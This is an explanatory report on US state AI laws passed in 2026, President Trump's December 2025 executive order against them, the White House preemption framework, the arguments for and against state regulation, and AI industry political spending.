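# State AI laws in the United States in 2026 and President Trump's order against them

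## How American states came to regulate AI

State governments have written most of the laws in the United States that deal specifically with artificial intelligence (AI). These laws cover chatbots that talk with children, software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the use of AI to manage workers, and the risk that the most powerful models could contribute to a catastrophe. Congress has passed no general law on AI, either to replace the state laws or to override them. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and look for ways to withhold federal money from states that had them. Both Democratic-led and Republican-led states continued to pass AI laws through 2026.

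### Who may make the rules

A state may legislate on almost anything within its borders unless the US Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. States have long used that power to regulate insurance, employment, the professions and consumer fraud, and much of their AI regulation extends that work. When a federal statute conflicts with a state statute, the federal one displaces it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or preemption can follow from the conflict itself, for example when nobody could obey both laws at once.

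The minimum wage illustrates the choices open to Congress. Federal law sets it at $7.25 an hour and lets states go higher, as about thirty do, so the federal figure is a floor. If Congress barred states from requiring more than $7.25, that figure would become a ceiling, and the higher state minimums would no longer apply. Congress could also impose a moratorium by forbidding states to pass or enforce any minimum-wage law for ten years, with or without a federal wage to replace the state ones.

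In an executive order, a president tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. If a president ordered the Justice Department to fight every state minimum wage above $7.25, employers in those states would still owe the higher wage until a court blocked the state law, Congress preempted it or the state repealed it. Agencies can sue, and they can attach conditions to some grants. They can also write regulations that preempt state law, but only within the authority that Congress has given them. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, a newsletter from MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for clients, says that only preemption by Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws.

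### From the first broad bills to the December 2025 order

State interest in AI grew very fast after 2022. Legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The most ambitious of the early bills set rules for AI across many industries.

Colorado went furthest. Its legislators have introduced more than 108 AI bills since 2021, according to *State Spotlight*, a profile of the state's AI legislation, and in May 2024 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the first broad act. It covered "consequential decisions", those about a person's job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, schooling or public services. It required both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them on customers, workers or the public, to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems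 and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Polis had misgivings from the start and asked the legislature to rework the act before it took effect. Legislators first postponed it to 30 June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that consists mainly of duties to notify and disclose, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, an overview from Engine, a lobby group for start-ups.

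Broad bills failed in other states. Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models in September 2024. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed one on high-risk AI systems in March 2025. Connecticut's legislators failed in two sessions to pass a bill that would have imposed duties on AI developers and deployers.

In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He objected to its "overly broad restrictions", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a review of that year's bills by the law firm Jenner & Block. He also vetoed a bill to keep minors from using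 certain companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with the user. He said adolescents need to learn to use AI safely.

Governors were still willing to regulate AI. In the same year, California and New York each adopted separate laws on companion chatbots and on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models.

Opponents of state AI laws also sought a moratorium in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. Republican senators reworked the ban and tied it to federal broadband money, but members of both parties still opposed it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and failed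 again amid opposition from both parties. Congress did pass a narrow AI measure in 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes, within 48 hours.

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025, after two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws by statute had failed. The order could not block those laws itself, and all of them were still in force the next day.

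### What the states passed in 2026

On 14 June 2026, six months after the signing, Marc Levy of the Associated Press (AP) reported on the result in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy non-profit whose members come from industry, universities and civic groups, told Levy that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before and that Republicans were among the sponsors. The White House gave no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, though the Justice Department had joined an existing lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act, as Engine notes.

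Levy's main finding was that legislators had turned from the wide-ranging bills that governors had vetoed or derailed to narrower ones, often about situations where people deal with AI without knowing it. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had passed laws on chatbots. Many states wanted companies to tell users they were talking to a machine and to limit what a chatbot may do with a minor. Colorado now required companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, and Connecticut required employers to disclose AI tools to workers and applicants. Connecticut, Utah and Washington wanted developers to embed data in AI-made photos and video so users could recognise them.

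The Illinois legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to mass deaths or very large damage. The bill followed the California and New York laws and added an independent audit. The vote was nearly unanimous, so most Republican legislators backed the kind of law that the White House opposed. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the AP. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July and complained at the signing that Congress and the president ought to be passing something similar (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, still listed only Illinois, California and New York as states with laws on frontier developers.

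California acted last among the large states. On 30 September Newsom signed a package that bars employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline a worker. He had vetoed another version of that rule a year earlier. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists laws that protect doctors' judgement when AI is part of patient care and a ban on removing the digital watermarks that identify AI-made content.

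The table gives the states in the AP report, with California added.

| State | Governing party | Subjects of AI laws passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Firing and discipline; patient care; marking of AI-made content |
| Colorado | Democratic | Chatbots; notice of AI in consequential decisions |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Companion chatbots; notice to workers and applicants; marking of AI-made content; pricing |
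| Illinois | Democratic | Catastrophic risk from the largest models |
| Oregon | Democratic | Chatbots |
| Washington | Democratic | Companion chatbots; marking of AI-made content; health insurers |
| Idaho | Republican | Chatbots |
| Iowa | Republican | Chatbots; health insurers |
| Nebraska | Republican (the legislature is officially nonpartisan) | Chatbots; pricing |
| Utah | Republican | Marking of AI-made content |

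Some Republican-led states held back. Florida's House refused to take up a package of AI rules that Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had asked for, and its speaker said Trump had made clear that the matter belonged to the federal government. In Utah, a bill similar to the California and New York laws stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence message that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

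Democratic-led and Republican-led states have nonetheless begun to pass AI laws on more of the same subjects. In 2025 only California and New York, both Democratic-led, passed laws on companion chatbots. By 1 July 2026, six Democratic-led and eight Republican-led states had passed such a law or something close to it, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), a survey by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Restrictions on health insurers' use of AI and on AI-driven pricing also came from both parties. The parties have agreed on topics more than they have worked together. The share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026.

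Over the same months, Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado's retreat as the chief example. New York is a partial exception because its Senate passed a bill similar to Colorado's original law and sent it to the Assembly in June.

The turn away from broad bills began before the December 2025 order, so the order did not cause it. The governors of California and Virginia had already vetoed such bills, and Colorado had postponed its law for the first time. The order may have had a smaller effect on what legislators chose instead. Trump had named child safety and data centres among the subjects that federal preemption should leave to the states, and the states legislated heavily on both. Brennen thinks these exemptions may have made the order less of a deterrent to legislators, but grants that both subjects would probably have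 drawn attention anyway.

### How many bills, and how many laws

Accounts of the 2026 sessions often start with a figure of more than 1,500 AI bills introduced. Engine gave this figure around June, for 45 states, without naming a tracker. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had counted only a little over 800 as of 20 March, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), and sessions were already beginning to wind down. The June figure may therefore well have come from MultiState, the other large tracker, which defines AI bills very broadly. By late November, the NCSL's total had also passed 1,500. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a blogger's annual review, cites an NCSL count of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. These are the latest totals for the year, but they are second-hand.

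A bill counts as introduced once a legislator files it, and most go no further. According to MultiState, under 15% of all state bills become law. Among the AI bills of 2026, about 18% did, according to NCSL figures. A bill that passes one chamber, like New York's bill on discrimination, must still pass the other. If it passes both, it goes to the governor, who may veto it, as Newsom did with the first No Robo Bosses Act. The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's decision when the AP described it in June, and it became law three weeks later.

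It is hard to tell from the bill counts whether states passed more AI laws in 2026 than in 2025. Brennen and colleagues, who count data-centre laws separately, found 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026. They had found 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025, and 159 in 46 states by the end of that year. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session in July, and California has since brought the number of states to at least 30. States would still have to pass many more laws in the autumn to match 2025. Party control explains little of the difference between states, since 61% of those under full Republican control had passed an AI law by July, against 69% of those under full Democratic control. The NCSL's count of 280 is far above 109 partly because it covers nearly five more months, but a different definition probably accounts for much of the gap.

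The number of state AI laws depends heavily on what counts as one. MultiState counted 145 enacted in 2025, including laws on study committees, budget items, school programmes, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum counts only bills likely to affect how private companies build or use AI, and it found 210 of those in 2025. When its report *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) appeared that October, governors had signed eleven of them and had yet to decide on nine more. Even if they had signed all nine, the total would have been about one-seventh of MultiState's. MultiState describes most state AI laws to date as not very substantive, or as placing no duties on developers or deployers.

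The same caution applies to the 280 laws of 2026, because far fewer of them require companies to do anything differently. Jones (2026), writing for a trade association of technology firms in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reported that nearly every state with a legislative session that year considered AI bills. The association expects more in 2027.

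## The case for a single national standard

The White House sees this growth in state law as a danger to an industry that is racing foreign rivals. In the December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump wrote that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that state laws were getting in their way. He wanted Congress to adopt one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty different ones. Until Congress did so, federal agencies were to use their existing powers to hold back the most onerous state laws.

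### What the order told federal agencies to do

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. He suggested challenging laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt, or that the attorney general considers unlawful for some other reason. The task force can target a law for conflicting with White House policy, but a court can block that law only on legal grounds such as these.

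The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and say which of them the task force should look at. The list had to include any law that requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech. The department could also identify state laws it thought good for innovation.

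States with listed laws were to lose access, as far as federal law allowed, to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme that does not go into building networks. The programme pays states to extend fast internet connections, and changes under Trump had left part of its budget unspent. Other agencies had to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could refuse them to states that pass conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law might still get its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period.

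The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a company that changes a true output into a false one deceives its customers, which federal law forbids. Federal law would therefore preempt a state law that required the change.

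Last, Trump asked his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, the only part of the order that exempted any subjects. The proposal could not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or the state's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could exempt other topics later.

| Tool | Who acts | Deadline | Exempt subjects |
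|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against states | Justice Department task force | Task force in place by 10 January 2026 | None |
| List of onerous laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | None |
| Condition on BEAD money | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | None |
| Conditions on other grants | All agencies with discretionary grants | None | None |
| Disclosure standard | FCC | Proceeding opens within 90 days of the Commerce list | None |
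| Statement on truthful outputs | FTC | 11 March 2026 | None |
| Proposal for legislation | White House advisers | None | Child safety; data centres; state use of AI; topics to be decided |

The administration could therefore put a state law on chatbots and children on the Commerce list, deny the state a grant over it or have the task force sue, all without breaching the order. Legislators who felt safe writing such laws were relying on the administration's priorities, because the order's text did not protect them.

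### What the White House asked of Congress

The proposal came out on 20 March 2026. According to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, prepared the four-page document, which makes 27 recommendations. These are requests to Congress and have no legal force.

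The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would forbid states to do three things:

- **Regulate AI development.** This would probably end the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers.
- **Penalise a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model.** If a swindler used a chatbot to write scam letters, a state could prosecute the swindler but could not fine the company that built the chatbot.
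- **"Unduly burden" the use of AI for something that is lawful without it.** An employer may sort job applications by hand, so a state could not put heavy duties on employers merely because they sort them with software. How heavy is too heavy, the White House left open.

States would keep their laws of general applicability, meaning laws that treat conduct the same way whether or not AI is involved, such as a ban on fraud. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centres and their rules on how their own agencies buy and use AI.

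The framework's exemption for child-protection laws is narrower than the order's. The order exempted state AI laws "relating to" child safety, while the framework calls on Congress to spare "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Such a ban would clearly survive. A statute written only for companion chatbots might not, because it applies only to AI, even though Trump had told his advisers to leave laws of that kind alone. Another passage in the framework mentions "particular laws to protect children" but lists them among the laws of general applicability, so it is unclear whether a chatbot law would qualify. Fourteen states had passed a companion-chatbot law or something close to one by July, so Congress's wording could affect many states.

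The framework would put federal rules in place of only some of the state laws it overrides. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages, for instance by asking a parent, and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For the most powerful models, the White House asked only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them and consult their developers. It wanted no new federal regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

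Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the document "thin on details". That criticism best fits the federal duties that would replace state law, which are mostly unspecific, whereas the limits on states are fairly specific.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a single standard, as the White House and its allies make it, has five premises:

1. AI development crosses state lines, so Congress should govern it.
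2. Differing state laws cost small companies the most.
3. Without a federal standard, the strictest large state ends up ruling the others.
4. Some state laws force AI models to give untrue outputs.
5. Delay helps China.

A company may train a model in one state, run it in a second and sell it in all fifty. The White House calls AI development "inherently interstate" and says it bears on foreign policy and national security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the constitutional case to a House committee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. The Constitution puts Congress in charge of commerce between the states, and courts may strike down a state law that burdens this commerce substantially more than it benefits the state. Thierer argued that Congress should act without waiting for the courts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy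 think tank, studied technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food and found that Congress had preempted state laws mainly to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to restrain outlier states, and to draw on federal expertise.

These arguments show that Congress may act, but not that states must stay out until it does. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from farms that keep pigs in tight pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. Many AI laws also deal with events that happen in one place, such as a firm dismissing a worker or a teenager talking to a chatbot at home. When the framework appeared, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom called protecting residents "a core state responsibility", the Daily Herald reported. The interstate argument is much stronger for training models than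 for using them, and the framework partly reflects this by banning state rules on development outright while barring only "undue" burdens on use.

Industry groups most strongly emphasize the harm to small firms. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* argues that large companies can absorb the cost of vague and inconsistent rules but newcomers cannot, which reduces competition. That is plausible where a law applies to companies of every size, but states can exempt small firms without help from Congress by writing a threshold into the law. The frontier laws, for example, don't cover ordinary start-ups, so preempting them would relieve the largest companies. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, warns that preemption could entrench the industry's power by weakening state regulators.

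California is the large state that supporters of preemption have in mind. The full title of the hearing at which Thierer testified included the words "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication". A company that sells everywhere may find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest rule than to build several, and then people in Texas live under a rule made by legislators they cannot vote out. This is a serious complaint about democracy, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about fifty regimes. If companies follow California's rule everywhere, they already face something close to a single standard, and the dispute is over who wrote it and how strict it is. Supporters can answer that some rules spread this way while others, such as the wording of notices, still differ by state, but they would then have to say which laws cause which problem.

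Trump cited Colorado's 2024 act as an example of a law that distorts AI output. He wrote that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might "even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, likewise condemns "Colorado-style ideological mandates", which it distinguishes from protections such as child safety and transparency.

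The worry is partly sound. If a lender's software predicts who will repay, and one group has in fact repaid less often, forcing equal scores could make the predictions less accurate. But software also learns from skewed records. If a company seldom promoted capable women, a model trained on its promotions will score women too low, and correcting the scores makes them more accurate. The Colorado act also didn't prescribe any outputs. This premise looks like the weakest of the five, and it lost its main example when Colorado replaced the act in May 2026.

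Taken alone, the argument about competition with China mainly supports preempting the three frontier laws. The order refers to a "race with adversaries", and Leading the Future, the industry's largest political network, promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). Supporters reason that complying with state laws takes time and money away from research, which helps Chinese competitors. But a chatbot rule in Iowa or a notice to a loan applicant in Colorado has little to do with who trains the best model. Supporters could reply that sales pay for training, so anything that slows adoption also slows research, but that link is less direct and they would need figures to support it.

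The White House framework also lets states decide where data centres may go. Companies need data centres to train models, so this power could slow the industry more than most AI laws. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Accepting all five premises does not settle whether to block state laws before a national standard exists. The order tries to block them, and the coalition behind the R Street letter wants temporary preemption to give Congress room to write a framework. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* makes the same case for a "narrowly tailored" pause. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected to the 2025 moratorium because it would have blocked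 state laws without replacing them. Twenty states, for example, had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. The premises about cost and competition support having one good national rule, but supporting a pause before that rule exists also requires assuming that Congress will use the time to write it.

### Who pays for the campaign

Most of the disclosed money comes from a few people. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. These gifts make up $75 million of the $80.8 million the network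 raised, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile on a site that tracks technology money in politics. NOTUS also names the AI company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the donors. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its support is at least consistent with the argument about small firms.

The network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it supports candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, runs advertisements for federal regulation and does not have to disclose its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains.

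Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on 50 races in the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. It spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's law on frontier developers and was running for Congress.

Larger figures are common, but they measure other things. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate seats, but about half of that came from groups other than Leading the Future, mainly Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. The $250 million figure in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. In March, former Trump aide Taylor Budowich announced a $100 million campaign for the president's AI agenda, according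 to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported hearing "surprisingly little" from it. The super PAC totals also leave out what companies pay lobbyists in Washington.

Technology companies also spend on state elections to influence the legislators who write AI laws. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups in legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

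The spending on federal races had few visible results. Bores lost the June primary despite about $15 million from Public First, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million from two committees linked to Leading the Future for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who then lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections.

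## The case for state laws, in Republican-led and Democratic-led states

Within days of the December 2025 order, legislators in both parties said they would keep regulating AI. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, agreed with Trump about "not overregulating" but did not think Washington had "the right to take away my right to protect my constituents", according to Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). Brianna Titone, a Democrat who sponsored Colorado's 2024 act, called the order "a bunch of hot air". Both were defending the states' power to regulate AI, which Republican-led states have used mostly to protect children from chatbots and Democratic-led states have used more broadly.

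### The federalism argument

Federalism is the division of power between Washington and the states, and the federalist argument for state AI laws starts from the fact that Congress has passed no general AI law. Thad Claggett, a Republican in Ohio's House, told Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that he knew how hard Congress finds "leading-edge stuff", and that Ohio would keep working to protect its people in the meantime. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas at Austin's law school made a good counterargument in Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025). He said that state rules on how companies train or deploy models in effect bind the whole country, and that no state may act as if "stepping into the shoes of Congress". Like the White House's interstate argument, this has more force against California's frontier law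 than against an Iowa rule about what a chatbot tells a child. It also leaves the country without a general AI law. The Senate refused in July 2025 to bar states from regulating AI, but that vote shows only that senators disliked a ban that came without federal rules.

Sponsors also say that AI is already hurting their residents. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) named Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16, whose families blame chatbots for their suicides. We cannot tell from a few deaths how common such harm is, or whether an on-screen warning would have prevented any of it. Families can already sue under older law. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University and wants states to do more, notes in NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess* that state courts have applied product liability law for over a century. Unlike a lawsuit, though, a duty to refer a suicidal teenager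 to a crisis line applies before the injury. The frontier laws need a separate defence because the catastrophes they address have not happened.

Another argument for state laws is that states can try out rules and correct them faster than Congress would. Iowa offers some support. In July 2026 Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican who represents part of the state in Congress, introduced a federal chatbot bill that copies Iowa's new law, according to her office's *Rep. Miller-Meeks Introduces Bill to Shield Kids from Predatory AI* (2026). But nobody had yet measured the Iowa law's effects, so she copied it without evidence that it worked.

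Colorado's 2024 act never served as a policy experiment, because the state replaced it before it took effect. No company ever had to comply with the original act, so Colorado never found out what its duties would cost or whether they would reduce discrimination. Critics see the replacement as proof that the first broad law was badly written, while defenders see a state correcting its own mistake, and the facts fit both readings.

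States also have a long tradition of protecting consumers and children. Mock lists powers that the order does not affect: a state can set design standards for products, tax them, require their makers to carry insurance, or refuse to buy from a company. That tradition clearly covers a law on chatbots and teenagers, but it is less clear whether it covers a law on AI-assisted biological weapons. Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of Utah's House, said he understood the White House's concern about a state bill that strayed into national security, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026).

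The last argument is that the president, in Titone's words, "doesn't have the authority to supersede state law", though she accepted that Congress does. She is right about the president's power, but a threat can stop a bill without having legal force. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, an advocacy group in Utah, told Axios that a White House memo sent in the middle of the session had caused enough confusion to "doom" a transparency bill there. Legislatures must also pass a budget during the session, as NEPC notes in its essay, so a possible loss of federal money is especially worrying then. But Stanford CIS (2025), a law school centre on the internet and society, judged that a federal effort to challenge every state AI law "simply does not scale". States kept passing AI laws, so the threat seems to have stopped only particular bills.

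### Republican sponsors and their votes

In the four Republican-led states that the AP named in June, most of the votes were lopsided. Opposition was sizeable only in Idaho, where 12 of the 33 senators who voted were against the chatbot bill (Idaho Legislature, *Senate Bill 1297*, 2026). PolicyRisk (2026), a bill-tracking site, lists both of the bill's named sponsors as Republicans.

| State | Subject | Main backers | Vote | Signed in 2026 by |
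|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Chatbots | Sen. Ben Toews and Rep. Jaron Crane, Republicans | Senate 21–12, House 54–12 | Brad Little, 31 March |
| Iowa | Chatbots | Rep. Austin Harris, Republican, with Democratic support | Unanimous in both chambers | Kim Reynolds |
| Nebraska | Chatbots, within a bill on farm data | Sen. Eliot Bostar, Democrat; Sen. Mike Jacobson, Republican | 49–0 | Jim Pillen, 14 April |
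| Utah | Intimate deepfakes and marking of AI-made content | Rep. Ariel Defay, Republican | House 66–0, Senate 23–3 | Spencer Cox, 24 March |

Harris argued that the Iowa bill was necessary because AI had led people to harm themselves, and called it "a start for now", according to Iowa Public Radio's *AI safeguards for minors bill awaits governor’s signature* (2026). Aime Wichtendahl, a Democrat, supported it for much the same reason and wished it had come up earlier in the session.

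Bostar, a Democrat, wrote Nebraska's chatbot bill, and his colleagues added it to a farm-data privacy bill that Jacobson had introduced at the governor's request, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). Representatives of Google, a state technology association and the Omaha chamber of commerce testified for Bostar's bill. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists no opponents. Because Google supported the bill, the unanimous vote for it is weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on a bill that the industry fought.

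Utah's legislators passed Defay's bill but not their own companion-chatbot bill, which passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. In Tennessee, also Republican-led, Governor Bill Lee signed an act on 1 April that restricts what companies may claim about AI systems in health care, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 1, 2026*.

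Governors said little about these laws. The Office of the Governor of Iowa (2026) listed the chatbot act among newly signed bills, with a one-line description and no comment from Reynolds. Idaho's Little talked about AI at a signing that March, but the bill was about AI in schools. "Nobody's putting that genie back in the bottle," he said (Lincoln (2026), *‘The genie’s out of the bottle:’ Little signs artificial intelligence education bill*). Utah's Cox had made the fullest case of the four before the order. He held that protecting children from AI was the states' job. He also warned, in an article with the head of his commerce department, that "premature or overly broad regulation" can stifle innovation (Cox and Busse (2025), *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*).

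### How Republicans squared the laws with loyalty to Trump

The easiest defense of state laws was that Trump had never objected to protecting children. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, wrote after Trump signed the order that state laws protecting children from online predators would stay in effect, the Daily Herald reported. The White House later told the AP that it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or to protect consumers and children. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said he expected his own proposals to be "very consistent" with the order, and that Florida had a right to adopt them regardless.

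These assurances came from officials, and the order's own exemption for child safety applies only to the proposal to Congress. Mock accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors on this point. In Texas, where legislators from both parties opposed the order, Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump’s order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that it was unclear how the administration would apply the exemption. The doubts proved reasonable in February, when the White House opposed the Utah transparency bill, a Republican-sponsored measure that included protections for children.

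Other Republicans said that state AI laws were conservative. On 3 March 2026, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states sent Trump a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. After praising his work on AI, they called state lawmaking "a matter of federalism", a principle that "conservatives have long defended", and asked the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws. Thirteen of the 51 were Ohio legislators. Toews, Crane, Harris and Defay, the Republicans most visibly behind the new laws, did not sign.

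Critics on the right also took care to blame the president's advisers rather than the president. The March letter complained of "officials seeking to pressure lawmakers". In Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said that Sacks was "completely" misleading Trump. The Deseret News article, written for Utah's Republicans, called loyalty a political virtue but said it "should go both ways". It accused the architects of White House AI policy of breaking a promise to Republican-led states.

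Sponsors could also avoid what the White House cared about most. Cabrera reported that Republican leaders in Utah opposed regulating the development of AI because they feared companies would leave the country for laxer laws. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the transparency bill, insisted that it did not regulate development, since it only called for companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but the White House still opposed it.

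### Defiance in Democratic-led states, and where the wings differ

Democrats, unlike Republicans, did not have to weigh their objections against loyalty to Trump. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's law on frontier developers, said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "We will see them in court." Newsom called the order a "con". Alex Bores of New York said that states "must fight back", and James Maroney, who was drafting AI legislation in Connecticut's Senate, told Pluribus News that the order "doesn't change my plans".

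Mary Edly-Allen, an Illinois Democrat, told the Daily Herald in December that the order showed how much influence technology leaders had over Trump. In June, after the near-unanimous vote for her bill, she said Illinois was "pretty independent". The vote is better evidence of independence than her remark, since a Democrat in Illinois risks very little by defying Trump.

Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, broke with his party. A year after he signed the 2024 act, his spokesperson said he supported the House Republicans' proposed moratorium, Stateline reported.

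Republican-led and Democratic-led states differ most in what they regulate. Both have passed laws on chatbots and children, but the three laws on frontier developers all came from Democratic-led states. So did the 2026 rules on notice of AI in consequential decisions, on AI in hiring and on dismissal by software. Idaho's chatbot law protects developers. According to PolicyRisk, a company that builds a model is not liable under it when another company's chatbot service breaks the rules. The White House asked Congress for a similar protection in March. A federal law that preempted state AI laws other than chatbot rules would therefore override little of what most Republican-led states have passed, but much of what California, Colorado and Illinois have.

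### Joint letters against preemption

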